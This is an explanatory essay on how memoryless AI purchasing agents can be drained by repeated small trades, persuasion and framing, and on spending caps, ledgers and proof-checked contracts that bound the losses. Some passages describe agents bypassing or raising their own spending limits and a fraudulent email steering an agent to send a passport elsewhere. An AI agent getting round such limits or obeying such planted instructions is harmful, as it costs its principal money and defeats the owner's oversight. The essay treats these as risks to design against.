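# Spending caps, allowlists and trade restrictions as safeguards for AI agents without memory

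## How an agent without memory can be exploited by small repeated trades

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that searches, compares, negotiates and increasingly pays on someone's behalf. The person or organisation whose money it spends is its principal. Many agents begin each task with no record of earlier ones. A counterparty who deals with such an agent repeatedly can remember what worked, while the agent cannot, so a trade that costs the principal one dollar can recur thousands of times without the agent recognising the repetition. Some safeguards can be built into the agent's wallet, its payment system or the rules of the market where it trades, rather than into the agent itself. Spending caps limit how much it can pay, allowlists limit whom it can pay, and trade restrictions limit which exchanges it can make. How well each safeguard protects the principal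 depends on how the losses arise, a mechanism whose basic form decision theorists described in the 1950s.

### The money pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a story about a dean who has offered an academic a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The academic prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C) because the salary is much higher, and pays the dean $20 to switch. The academic then pays another $20 for an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B), which has more prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason, the academic pays a third $20 to return to contract A. The academic now holds the original contract, is $60 poorer, and still prefers C to A.

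A money pump is a series of trades, like these, that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together return it to its starting position with less money. The dean succeeds because the academic has cyclic preferences. The academic prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whichever contract the academic holds, another one looks better. Fairly sensible rules can produce cyclic preferences. Gustafsson mentions the rule of preferring whichever option wins on at least two of three criteria. Suppose a shopping program ranks three products A-B-C on price, B-C-A on rating, and C-A-B on delivery time. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three criteria.

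The academic also follows what Gustafsson calls myopic choice, assessing each choice as if it were the only one the agent would ever make. An agent that knows the whole series of offers in advance can reason backwards from the last one. In the standard case, it then accepts the first swap, refuses the second and stops at C, so it doesn't pay for something it could have kept for free. But Gustafsson shows that a rearranged series of offers, the Upfront Money Pump, makes even an agent that reasons this way pay.

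Foresight of this kind requires the agent to know what is coming. Gustafsson makes that a condition of a convincing argument, because losing money to someone who knows more than you do need not show that you are irrational. He asks whether cyclic preferences are irrational, and the size of the loss hardly matters to that question. It matters a good deal to the principal, who loses the money whether or not the agent was rational. The principal also often faces a counterparty who knows more than the agent, simply because the counterparty remembers the previous trades. The standard money pump, which Gustafsson sets aside as unconvincing, is therefore the one to worry about in practice. The agent also can't rely on resolute choice (sticking to an earlier plan) or on a rule against accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down, unless something reminds it of the plan or the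 option.

### What a stateless agent lacks

A stateless agent remembers nothing from earlier sessions and relies on what its environment supplies. That may include its instructions, the contents of its wallet and the current offer, but not the history that explains how the wallet came to hold those contents.

People confuse three different limits on an agent's memory. An agent may lack memory within a session, for example because a long conversation has outgrown the text the model can take in and the software has dropped the beginning. An exploiter could then run a whole cycle of trades inside one conversation. An agent that lacks memory only between sessions can notice when all three trades in a cycle come up in the same conversation, but not when an exploiter spreads them over three conversations. Finally, many copies of one agent may run at once without sharing memory, so one copy can't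 use what another has just learned. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives this as one reason for studying forgetful players in game theory. An exploiter can work on several copies in parallel, even if each keeps a complete record of its own dealings.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes forgetful agents, which have lost an observation or the outcome of an earlier decision, from absent-minded agents, which cannot tell whether they have made a decision before. A stateless agent that holds C and is offered B is typically absent-minded, because it cannot tell whether this is its first swap of the day or its nine-hundredth. If its instructions stated that it had already traded today, it would be merely forgetful.

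There are good reasons to build agents without memory. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors and deletes whatever it learned about the patients it rejected. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that many users may deploy the same source code in different contexts, and that with software, unlike with people, it is clear beforehand what the agent will remember. This predictability helps a designer set limits that account for what the agent forgets. It presumably also helps an exploiter, who can rent a copy of the same model and test offers on it.

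### A running example

Suppose an agent without memory holds item A and will pay $1 for each of three swaps: A for C, C for B, and B for A. Each swap takes place in a new session, where the environment shows the agent only the item it holds, its balance and the current offer. After all three swaps, the agent holds A again and has spent $3.

The exploiter starts with one B and one C. The exploiter trades C to the agent for A, then B for C, then A for B, and ends up with one B and one C again, plus $3, ready to repeat the cycle. At 120 swaps an hour, the exploiter completes 40 cycles and takes $120 an hour, or $2,880 a day. After a day's 2,880 swaps, the agent holds item A, just as it did at the start.

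The loss over any stretch of time is a simple product:

loss = price per swap × accepted swaps per hour × hours

An outside limit has to keep one of these factors low or cap the total directly. Checking whether each swap is acceptable does neither, because in each swap the agent pays a small amount for something it prefers.

An agent can be exploited even if it doesn't accept every offer. Suppose it accepts a given offer with probability q and a refusal leaves no trace. The exploiter can then repeat the offer in new sessions, and needs 1/q attempts on average to make a sale. At 120 offers an hour and a q of 0.1, the principal still loses $12 an hour, or $288 a day. Even occasional lapses therefore matter when interpreting evidence about real models.

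### How far the example fits current models

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models, seven with downloadable weights and five proprietary, without a reasoning phase. Each question described two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation and asked the model to pick one with a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces. The portfolios came from a grid of 170 combinations, with returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. They asked each question twice, with the options swapped. Every question had its own isolated session, so the set-up resembles an agent without memory fairly closely.

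To look for cycles, Buchanan and Foster compared three portfolios in pairs. When a model preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, they checked whether it also preferred the first to the third. The share of cases in which it did ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The other seven models scored between 0.957 and 0.994. (The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest value, which overlooks Haiku's entry in the results table.) Buchanan and Foster conclude that cycles are rare but do occur, though Haiku failed the check in about one case in seven.

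These numbers are encouraging about the risk of a pure money pump, but they depend on how the question is worded. When Buchanan and Foster rephrased the instruction with neutral synonyms, the score of Gemma 2, a small Google model, fell from 0.986 to 0.890. The scores also leave out the effect of position, because Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders before testing for cycles. That is the right way to isolate a preference, but a real agent sees only one order, which the counterparty may have chosen. When two portfolios were about equally good, the seven open-weight models picked the same position in both orders in 42% of comparisons, though they never did so when one portfolio was plainly better. Asking four of the models to reason first increased the bias in three and changed its direction in the fourth.

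The study has two limits. It used one-token answers, which capture a default reaction, while a working agent may deliberate at length before it pays. It also used portfolios with two numbers attached, which are about as easy to rank consistently as anything an agent will meet.

Models are less consistent on other subjects. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: funnier jokes, moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain the inconsistencies,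 even with wording and order held fixed. A mixture of several rankings, each consistent in itself, often predicted the choices better. Their statistical test is stricter than a search for cycles because it also counts preferences that are weaker than they should be, so their results conflict less with Buchanan and Foster's than they first seem to. Still, a model that uses one ranking in this session and another in the next will accept a bad swap some of the time, which is enough for an exploiter who can keep asking.

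In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), no model passed a test of consistent ranking in all twelve sets of moral vignettes, although most choices fitted a single order. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) reports that current models are less coherent than earlier work had claimed, and that turning reasoning on seems to affect coherence more than model size does. Consistency in one domain is therefore weak evidence of consistency in another. Nobody has yet shown a deployed agent repeating a cycle of trades like the one in the running example for a day.

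### Losses that need no cycle

Repeated small exploitation is broader than the money pump because it includes any large number of trades that each cost the agent a little and together cost it a lot, whether or not they form a full cycle. It requires only a losing trade, an agent that accepts it, and nothing carried over from one trade to the next that would make the agent less likely to accept it again. Persuasion, framing and misjudged prices can each lead the agent to accept such a trade.

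Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the first two in money. They had models choose between two products matched on price, rating and specifications, added one sentence to one listing, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. That price increase is what the sentence is worth to the seller. For GPT-4o, a claim that the product was a best-seller with over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. A recommendation from audio experts was worth 19.8%, and a warning that only a few were left in stock was worth 1.6%. At an extra $17 each, about 170 purchases a day would cost a principal as much as the running example.

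Part of such a premium may be reasonable, because popularity and expert approval can indicate quality. That reasoning doesn't justify the premium in another test, where one listing said that nine out of ten buyers keep the product and the other said that one in ten returns it. The two statements are equivalent, but GPT-4o accepted a premium of about 22% for the first. Models differed widely in this test, with a premium of 7.6% for Claude Sonnet and zero for Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters). The audit ran 113,472 trials on seven models, but the trials were artificial two-way choices and the models were older ones, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to how much a live shopping agent would overpay.

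Buecheler and colleagues also measured, in terms of price, the effect of listing position that Buchanan and Foster had found. Being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price on highly price-sensitive models, and 14% on GPT-4o mini. On most models, a platform that controls the order of listings could therefore gain a few dollars on a $130 item just by changing that order.

Framing can make a money pump possible even when the agent has no cyclic preference. An agent might buy the headphones for $147 in one session, when it sees the best-seller claim, and sell them back for $130 in a later session, when it sees a plain description. It ends up where it started but $17 poorer, even though it may rank products consistently whenever they are described in the same way.

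In negotiation, a seller can exploit an agent without memory through the opening price. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that models could work out what the other side valued, yet the deals they reached depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what each side's priorities were worth. A seller can therefore open high in every new session and gain an advantage that a buyer's experience would normally reduce. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) simulates a year of trading in which the same suppliers return with the same private lowest price, so a buyer that records its deals can open each negotiation at or below the best price it has already won. The benchmark does not show closed deals again, so an agent that keeps no price history negotiates with a returning supplier as if they had never traded.

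If an agent repeatedly overpays for headphones, someone may eventually notice them accumulating and ask why, whereas a cycle of trades leaves the inventory unchanged, so the loss shows up only in the balance.

### The money pump index

Economists have a measure of how much a set of choices could cost the person who made them. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, introduced the money pump index in 2011. It starts from actual purchases. If a buyer pays for one basket when another was affordable, the buyer has revealed a preference for the first, and the difference in cost is a minimum estimate of what the preference is worth. When such preferences run in a circle, the index adds up the differences around the circle and divides by the total spent:

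index = sum of the cost differences ÷ sum of the amounts spent

*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) works through a small example with two baskets of goods and two sets of prices.

| | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First set of prices | 11 (bought) | 8 |
| Second set of prices | 7 | 9 (bought) |

At the first prices, the buyer paid 11 for basket 1 when basket 2 was available for 8, a difference of 3. At the second prices, the buyer paid 9 for basket 2 when basket 1 was available for 7, a difference of 2. An arbitrageur could buy basket 2 for 8 and basket 1 for 7, then resell them to this buyer for 9 and 11. The index is the arbitrageur's profit of 5 divided by the buyer's spending of 20, or 0.25. Kader then adds a third purchase costing 15, and the cycle through all three purchases yields a profit of 7 on spending of 35, for an index of 0.20.

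Echenique and colleagues applied the index to grocery records from 494 American households. Although 396 of the households made circular choices at some point, the typical index was only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 in an average month, and errors in the recorded prices could have accounted for it.

A low index is less reassuring for a stateless agent. Suppose the items in the running example sell for $100 and the agent pays $101 each time for the one it prefers. The index is then 3/303, about 1%, well below the typical household's figure. But no household repeats the cycle 960 times a day, and the index doesn't reflect how often the trades recur because it divides by spending. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) proposes a measure of the total amount an arbitrageur could extract from a consumer's behaviour, which is closer to what a principal would want to know. The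 original index also misses losses that involve no inconsistency, so an agent that pays $17 too much for the same product every day because of the same best-seller claim scores zero.

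## Commitments made by the agent and limits imposed on it

The academic who paid the dean $60 could have used resolve, by deciding beforehand to keep contract A and then refusing each better-looking contract even though the swap was still possible. The academic could also have used binding, by leaving all cash and cards at home, which would have made the swap impossible whatever the academic wanted by then. Spending caps, allowlists and trade restrictions work by binding. An agent without memory needs them more than the academic does, because resolve only works if the agent still has its plan when the offer arrives.

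### Ulysses at the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) opens with this passage and works out when a consumer should restrict their own future choices in a similar way.

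Strotz's consumer has a fixed stock to use up over some period and may revise the plan at any time. Satisfaction at a future date t carries a weight λ(t − τ), which depends on the distance between t and the present date τ. As time passes, these distances shrink, and the original plan can stop being the best one even though nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz proved that the consumer will keep confirming the original plan only if the weights fall at a constant rate, so that λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k. With any other weights, a consumer who overlooks the problem ends up a spendthrift, but one who recognizes it can precommit by permanently removing later options or arranging a penalty for using them. The consumer can also choose a plan that takes future disobedience into account.

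Unlike Strotz's consumer, a stateless agent can get into trouble even if its preferences stay the same. In the running example, they are the same in every session, and only the item the agent holds changes. The agent also cannot learn to precommit as the consumer does. He learns to distrust his future behaviour because he keeps abandoning his plans, but the agent forgets the plans it has abandoned. The principal therefore has to notice the problem and restrict the agent. A penalty is less effective here than a restriction because it deters only an agent that knows about it and cares.

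*Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007) sets out the philosopher Jon Elster's definition of binding. Agents bind themselves when they act now to remove at least one option they would otherwise have later, without adding any. Binding must also be easier and less burdensome than doing the right thing later without it. Verbeek's Ulysses is a commuter who wants to go home to dinner but knows that he will want a beer once his friends call him from a bar named the Sirens. He can bind himself by walking home another way.

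Strotz and Elster write about people who bind themselves, whereas a principal binds an agent. Rothwell (2025) argues in *Ulysses Rebound*, a dissertation about constitutions, that it is a mistake to require a commitment to be self-imposed. The principal's case hardly needs this argument, because a principal who puts a $10 daily budget on an agent's wallet is deciding today what may happen to their own money tomorrow.

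### Resolute choice

Decision theorists have long disputed whether resolve could serve the same purpose. The dispute centers on a principle called Decision-Tree Separability. A decision tree shows each point at which an agent must choose, called a choice node, and the branches that lead from it. According to the principle, whether an option at a node is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach from there. Strotz took the same view when he wrote that it is not rational to obey an old plan merely because it was once the best.

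Resolute choice rejects the principle. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes the version that Edward McClennen defended in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute agent looks at every outcome it could reach, picks one worth choosing, and follows the path that leads there. In the running example, the outcomes of one round are A for nothing, C for $1, B for $2 and A for $3. A for $3 can't be worth choosing when A is available for nothing. Suppose the agent settles on B for $2. It accepts two swaps and refuses the third, although before adopting the plan it would have paid another dollar to exchange B for A. According to McClennen, adopting the plan changes the agent's evaluations, so that by the third offer it judges B to be the better choice.

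Rabinowicz accepts that a resolute agent escapes the money pump, provided some outcome is worth choosing when all of them are available together. He calls the cycle of preferences benign if there is such an outcome and vicious if there is none. In a vicious cycle, the agent has no plan to stick to. McClennen avoids the difficulty by assuming that some outcome is always worth choosing.

Gustafsson is less accommodating. He finds six accounts of how resolve is supposed to work and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments.

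| Account of resolve | What happens once the agent has a plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan while preferring to deviate | Choosing against one's overall preference is irrational |
| Revision | It changes its preferences to fit the plan | If escape requires new preferences, the old ones still look irrational |
| Constraint | It loses the ability to deviate | Making a plan doesn't remove an ability |
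| Second-order | It gains a higher preference for steadfastness | Its overall preferences should already include that |
| Fine-grained | It counts keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | Having once adopted a plan is no reason to care about it now |
| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers to deviate | In the Upfront Money Pump it does prefer to deviate |

The fine-grained account has the most intuitive support. In an example from Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and is indifferent about which of her two children gets it. She flips a coin, and Abigail wins. The mother now prefers to give the treat to Abigail, so it seems rational for her to care about a part of the decision tree that she can no longer reach. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that a fair award to Abigail is a different outcome from an unfair one. He argues that money already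 lost to an exploiter is different because it is a sunk cost.

Verbeek's objection to the constraint account applies most directly to wallets. A device that removed the later trades would be an additional option at the start, just as Ulysses can sail past the Sirens tied or untied. It would change the decision problem without showing how to escape the original one. The extra option may also have a price, and if the price is high enough, the agent will rationally decline to bind itself and will still face the money pump. Verbeek also criticises a related theory, Scott Shapiro's, on which a genuine decision makes the alternative unavailable. If that were true, he writes, anyone could cure weakness of will by deciding.

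Rabinowicz takes a position between the two camps. He denies that resolve changes the problem, because a resolute agent "is not a robot" and could deviate at every step, but he also denies that rationality requires resolve. In his view, self-control over time is a useful ability that people have in varying degrees and can train, while the rationality of a choice depends on what the agent believes and values when making it. He compares a person over time to a married couple with shared assets. The wife ranks y first, x second and z last, while the husband prefers z to y. A trader charges the couple for three swaps, giving the wife y for x, the husband z for y, and the wife x for z. The couple has then paid three times to end up with what it had at the start, although neither spouse has cyclic preferences.

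The sessions of a stateless agent are much like that couple. They draw on one account but decide separately, and no session can hold another to a promise. Verbeek's defence of resolve is that a plan can make later conduct rational because people have reason to distrust their last-minute judgement, and because plans resist reconsideration unless new information turns up. A principal has good reason to distrust the agent's judgement in the middle of a sales pitch, but a plan can't resist reconsideration in a session that never received it. Writing the plan into the agent's instructions helps with a plan such as "refuse every paid swap", provided the agent complies. It doesn't help with "pay for two swaps and no more", because the agent doesn't know how many swaps other sessions have already paid for.

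### Taking the branch away

Suppose the principal caps total spending on swaps at $2. A policy engine, a program outside the model that checks each requested payment, enforces the cap. The agent pays $1 for C in one session and $1 for B in another. In a third session it holds B but prefers A, which is on offer for $1, so it requests the payment. The engine rejects the request because the total would be $3. The cap has reduced the agent's options from keeping B or buying A to only keeping B, which is the proper subset Elster describes.

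The agent never has to turn down a trade that it prefers in this sequence. It doesn't act against its preferences or revise them, and it need not care about an earlier plan. Its behaviour also satisfies Decision-Tree Separability, since keeping B is the only outcome it can still reach and therefore the best. Gustafsson thinks that cyclic preferences are irrational, and Rabinowicz thinks that exploitability alone doesn't show that they are, but on either view the agent has no other option here.

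Gustafsson's point that binding changes the decision problem still holds. It is a problem for a philosopher who wants to defend cyclic preferences, but not for a principal, who wants the decision problem changed. His point about the drawbacks of binding also applies, because an outside limit blocks legitimate trades. A principal who would lose more from blocked trades than from exploitation should leave the agent unbound. But it would be worth accepting a good deal of blocked trade to guard against a possible loss of $2,880 a day.

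### What each control has to record

Controls differ in whether they need to know what happened earlier. That matters more than usual when the agent doesn't know either.

| Control | Test applied to a requested payment | What the control must store |
|---|---|---|
| Per-transaction cap | amount ≤ cap | The cap |
| Allowlist | payee is on the list | The list |
| Fixed price list | purchase price ≤ listed price | The prices |
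| Cumulative budget | spent so far + amount ≤ budget | The budget and a running total |
| Rate limit | payments this period + 1 ≤ limit | The limit and a count of recent payments |

A cap, an allowlist and a fixed price list need settings but no record of past transactions, so they treat identical requests identically. If a $1 swap with a given seller passes a $5 cap once, it also passes when repeated 2,880 times that day. The result is an in-policy drain, a loss made up of transactions that each satisfy every per-transaction rule. A control that keeps no record can therefore stop a repeated loss only by prohibiting at least one of the trades in it. An allowlist does this if the exploiter isn't on it. A price list does this if it rules out one of the swaps in the cycle, and fixed prices of the right kind always will.

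A budget or rate limit can allow a trade on Monday morning and block the same trade that afternoon. This requires a ledger, a running record, kept outside the agent, of what the agent has spent or reserved.

### Whether a ledger is memory under another name

One objection to the ledger is that it gives the agent the memory it was supposed to do without. This is true of the system as a whole, since an agent together with a wallet that keeps a running total is not stateless. Paglieri argues in *Ulysses' will* that using external constraints is genuine self-control, though not willpower. He also considers whether it moves self-control outside the person, in line with the view that part of a person's mind lies outside the head. On that view, the ledger might count as part of the agent's mind. But the ledger differs from the agent's own memory in ways that matter to someone trying to rob the agent.

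Spending caps require less stored information than memory-based safeguards, which rely on the agent recalling earlier trades, refusals or trading partners. To enforce a $10 daily budget, the policy engine stores only the total spent since midnight, adds each proposed payment to it and checks whether the sum exceeds $10. A memory-based safeguard has to store enough detail for the agent to recognize that today's offer is last week's offer reworded, and the agent then has to look up the record, interpret it and act on it.

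The agent's notes and the ledger also differ in who can write to them. An agent typically writes its own notes, basing them on conversations with the counterparty. If a seller says that headphones usually cost $147, the agent may save that as a fact. The payment system writes to the ledger when money moves. A counterparty can't reduce the ledger's total by persuading the agent, but it can increase the total by getting the agent to spend. This uses up the budget and may block a legitimate purchase later in the day.

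The remaining difference is the power to alter old entries. An agent that manages its own notes can shorten, overwrite or delete them, sometimes at a counterparty's suggestion. A properly built ledger lets neither the agent nor the counterparty do this. If the agent has permission to edit the ledger, the distinction no longer holds and the complaint is valid.

Because a ledger only keeps a running total, it can't be used to distinguish good purchases from bad ones or to help the agent negotiate.

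### Whether a limit hides the problem

A deeper objection is that a limit hides incoherent preferences without fixing them. A similar dispute arises over the money pump itself. Some critics complain that Decision-Tree Separability amounts to assuming that agents have no memory. They say an agent that could survey the whole tree would foresee the pump and refuse the trades, and so could keep its cyclic preferences without losing money. Defenders reply that adding memory to the example doesn't address the original question, which was whether it makes sense to describe such an agent as trying to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Blocking the trades that would expose the cycle doesn't answer that question either.

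The critics are right that exploitation depends on the agent's surroundings as well as its preferences, so changing the surroundings can stop the loss. But they overstate what Decision-Tree Separability requires. An agent that satisfies it can remember everything, as long as it doesn't treat the past as mattering for its own sake. A stateless agent ignores the past because its inputs don't include it, not because it follows a theory of rationality.

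The defenders are right that a budget limits what bad judgement can cost without improving the judgement. In the running example, the item the agent ends up with depends on the size of the budget. With $1 to spend it finishes with C, with $2 it finishes with B, and with $3 it is back to A. With $10 it goes round the cycle three times and finishes with C. None of these results shows which item is best, so a principal who needs the agent to choose well has to fix its judgement separately. A policy engine that logs refusals can help expose the problem, because a long run of requests for the same three swaps is easy to spot.

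### When a limit is a real precommitment

A limit on an agent is a precommitment only if the agent can't bypass it, raise it or approve its own exception. Tying Ulysses to the mast, for example, worked because he had no way to cut the ropes.

An agent usually bypasses a spending limit by reaching the money another way. A $10 budget on a wallet does little if the agent can also use a credit card saved in the browser or open a second wallet with its own budget. The agent can also raise the limit if it holds the credentials that change the settings, which can easily happen when one account both makes payments and administers them. Neither requires ill intent, since a seller who has persuaded the agent that a pair of headphones is worth $147 may also persuade it that the limit is an error to work around.

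Exceptions are harder to handle because some requests for more money are legitimate. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his students how the shipmates know "which Ulysses to trust", the one who gave the order or the one who begs for release. The crew can't judge by how convincing he sounds, because he gave the order expecting to beg. A stateless agent persuaded by a good sales pitch will ask for an exception sincerely and with reasons, and its request may read exactly like a justified one. Someone the counterparty hasn't been talking to therefore has to decide, and several real wallets require the owner to approve any change to a limit. This binds the agent but not the owner, so an exploiter may try to get the agent to persuade the owner to raise the limit.

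### Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies these conditions in their strictest form. The parties first write a contract in a formal language, with constraints that must hold at every moment, such as a total budget. The agent then works inside the Airlock, a sandboxed program that holds the money, documents and credentials, and can act on the world only through the tools listed in the contract. With every tool call, the agent must submit a proof that the call complies with the contract. The Airlock itself determines what must be proved, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Otherwise it returns the reason to the agent, which can try again.

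To form that statement, the Airlock uses a model of each tool: a list, in mathematical form, of every state that the system might pass through while the tool runs. Write C for the constraints. In its simplest form, the statement for a requested call is:

for every state s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see, the model allows at least one result, and every result s′ that it allows satisfies C

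The proof must cover every possible result, so it covers fees, payments that fail halfway and facts hidden from the agent. There must also be at least one possible result, so the agent can't get approval for a call that the model doesn't describe.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a family that hires a travel agency's agent. The contract allows at most €2,000 in bookings including fees, permits only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It then books another hotel, rated 8, for €900. Later a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to a different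 address. The Airlock rejects that call too, although it has detected neither the conflict of interest nor the fraud.

In the running example, a $10 budget would require the agent to prove before each $1 payment that the amount spent plus $1 is at most $10. It can do so ten times. On the eleventh attempt the statement is false, so the agent cannot prove it, even if it has been persuaded to pay. A contract can also refer to history if the recorded state includes it. For example, a clause might forbid any swap that returns the agent to an item it held before with less money than it had then. The agent could then pay for C and for B, but could not prove that buying back A was permitted.

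The central theorem guarantees that the constraints hold from the start of the contract until it closes, for any sequence of requests, including malicious ones. The proof is by induction: the contract starts in a state that satisfies the constraints, and each permitted step preserves them. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The full guarantee, which extends from the system's records to the world outside, rests on seven assumptions:

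- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The model of each tool includes everything that the tool can do. If a booking service can add a fee that the model leaves out, the budget may fail.
- The contract starts in a permitted state, and the Airlock's own steps between calls keep it there.
- The Airlock runs as specified, and executes exactly the call that the agent proved safe.
- The records describe the world correctly, so that actual spending never exceeds recorded spending.
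- The constraints capture what the parties want to protect. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates can produce a useless trip.
- The agent has no other way to affect the money, the records or a tool while it runs.

None of these assumptions is about the agent's honesty, competence or memory. The fourth means the agent can't raise the limit or grant itself an exception, and the last is that it can't bypass the limit.

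Ciliberto and colleagues distinguish the Airlock from a policy engine, which has to decide by itself whether to allow an action and can therefore enforce only rules simple enough to decide on the spot. The Airlock leaves the agent to find a proof and only checks it, which is much easier, so the contract can contain any constraint that the parties can state precisely. However, an agent that can't find a proof can't act, even when the action is safe. No general procedure can decide every statement that the contract might require the agent to prove. Even when a proof exists, the agent may not find it in time, because each proof refers to a recent view of a changing system and is accepted only for a limited period. Ciliberto and colleagues haven't yet measured how often agents find proofs in time, how many resources the search uses or how much useful work gets done. For an ordinary budget, the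 proof is a line of arithmetic that a policy engine can do itself, so most spending limits need only a policy engine.

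## Caps on single payments and on total spending

UK Finance, the banking trade body, describes two caps on British contactless cards. A single tap is limited to £100, and a background limit requires the PIN after a certain number of taps or a certain amount of spending, at most £300. Since March 2026, the regulator has let banks with strong fraud controls choose other figures. The £100 limit stops a thief without the PIN from buying a £500 television, but not from buying fifty £10 rounds of drinks. The background limit prevents that by adding up the purchases. An agent's wallet can have the same two limits, and simple arithmetic gives the amount an exploiter could take under each.

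### What a per-transaction cap bounds

Let e be the principal's loss on each trade, which in the running example is the $1 the agent pays for each swap. If the per-transaction cap is above $1, the policy engine approves every swap, and the principal loses n × e over n swaps, the same as without a cap. Lowering the cap from $50 to $5 would not reduce this loss. Lowering it below $1 would block the swaps, but also every other purchase of $1 or more.

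A per-transaction cap limits how much any one mistake can cost. Under a $50 cap, an exploiter needs at least 58 payments to get $2,880, a day's takings in the running example. This protects a person quite well, since most people would grow suspicious long before the 58th request. A stateless agent doesn't remember earlier requests, so the cap only delays the exploiter, by 29 minutes at 120 payments an hour.

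### What a cumulative budget bounds

A cumulative budget B limits the total. In each period,

loss ≤ the smaller of n × e and B

With a $100 daily budget, the agent in the running example makes 100 swaps in 50 minutes, and the engine then refuses every payment until the next day. The daily loss falls from $2,880 to $100. But the budget renews each day, so the exploiter can still take $3,000 over a 30-day month, compared with $86,400 without the budget. A budget that never renews would limit the total loss to $100, but someone would have to top it up by hand whenever it ran out.

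*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system that applies both caps to agents paying for data one request at a time. The system blocks any payment over $10 and any payment that would take the day's total above $100. In a small test with scripted requests, some normal and some abusive, turning on the two rules cut total spending from $550 to $400 and blocked 30 more requests. The $400 is four times the daily budget, presumably because the test program cleared the ledger between scenarios, just as a principal's budget resets every midnight.

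A daily budget that resets at midnight can let an exploiter take twice the limit in a short time. Under a budget of $100 a day, an exploiter who begins at 11:10 p.m. can take $100 by midnight and another $100 by 12:50 a.m. A rolling budget prevents this by adding up spending over the previous 24 hours at every request. *AESP* (2026), a design for a payment protocol, checks the single amount first and later compares rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals with their limits. Combining several windows limits losses more tightly than using any one of them. With limits of $100 a day and $600 a month, the agent can still spend $100 on a busy day, but an exploiter can take only $600 in a month instead of the $3,000 that the daily limit alone would allow.

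*AESP* gives an agent with several policies the union of their permissions, so the loosest applicable budget sets the limit. A principal who adds an emergency policy with a $1,000 budget also raises the limit for the exploiter, unless that policy has conditions the exploiter can't meet.

Some systems refill the budget continuously. Spark, which moves pools of cryptocurrency between approved venues, calculates the amount available at any moment as

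available = the smaller of (amount left at the last update + refill rate × time since then) and the maximum

Spark calls this a rate limit, although it restricts amounts, not the number of transactions. The most that can be taken out in time T is the maximum plus the refill rate times T. With a maximum of $100 and a refill of $100 a day, an exploiter could take nearly $200 in the first 24 hours and about $3,100 in 30 days, slightly more than under a rolling budget. But the ledger only has to store the amount left and the time of the last update, rather than the date and size of every recent payment, as a rolling budget requires.

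### Gross and net counting

The discussion so far has treated the whole payment as a loss. Usually the agent gets something for its money, and then the loss depends on how much each trade deducts from the budget. If each trade deducts p and costs the principal e, a budget of B allows B/p trades, rounded down, and the total loss is e times that number. With a $1,000 daily budget, the agent that pays $147 for $130 headphones can buy six pairs for $882, and the principal loses $102. The principal can lose the full $1,000 only if the seller delivers nothing of value.

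If the wallet instead records each swap in the running example as a $51 purchase and a $50 sale, a gross cap counts only the purchases. A $1,000 gross cap allows 19 purchases, which total $969, and refuses the 20th, which would bring the total to $1,020. The principal loses $19 over those 19 swaps. Bookkeeping also changes what a per-transaction cap does, since a $50 cap allows a swap recorded as a $1 payment but blocks one recorded as a $51 purchase. The principal therefore has to know how the wallet records an exchange to predict what either cap will allow.

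A gross cap restricts honest trading as tightly as it restricts exploitation. An agent that buys and resells stock for its principal also has to stop after 19 purchases of $51, even if it profits on every one. To let the agent buy $50,000 of stock a day, the principal has to raise the gross cap to $50,000, which lets the exploiter complete 980 swaps and take $980.

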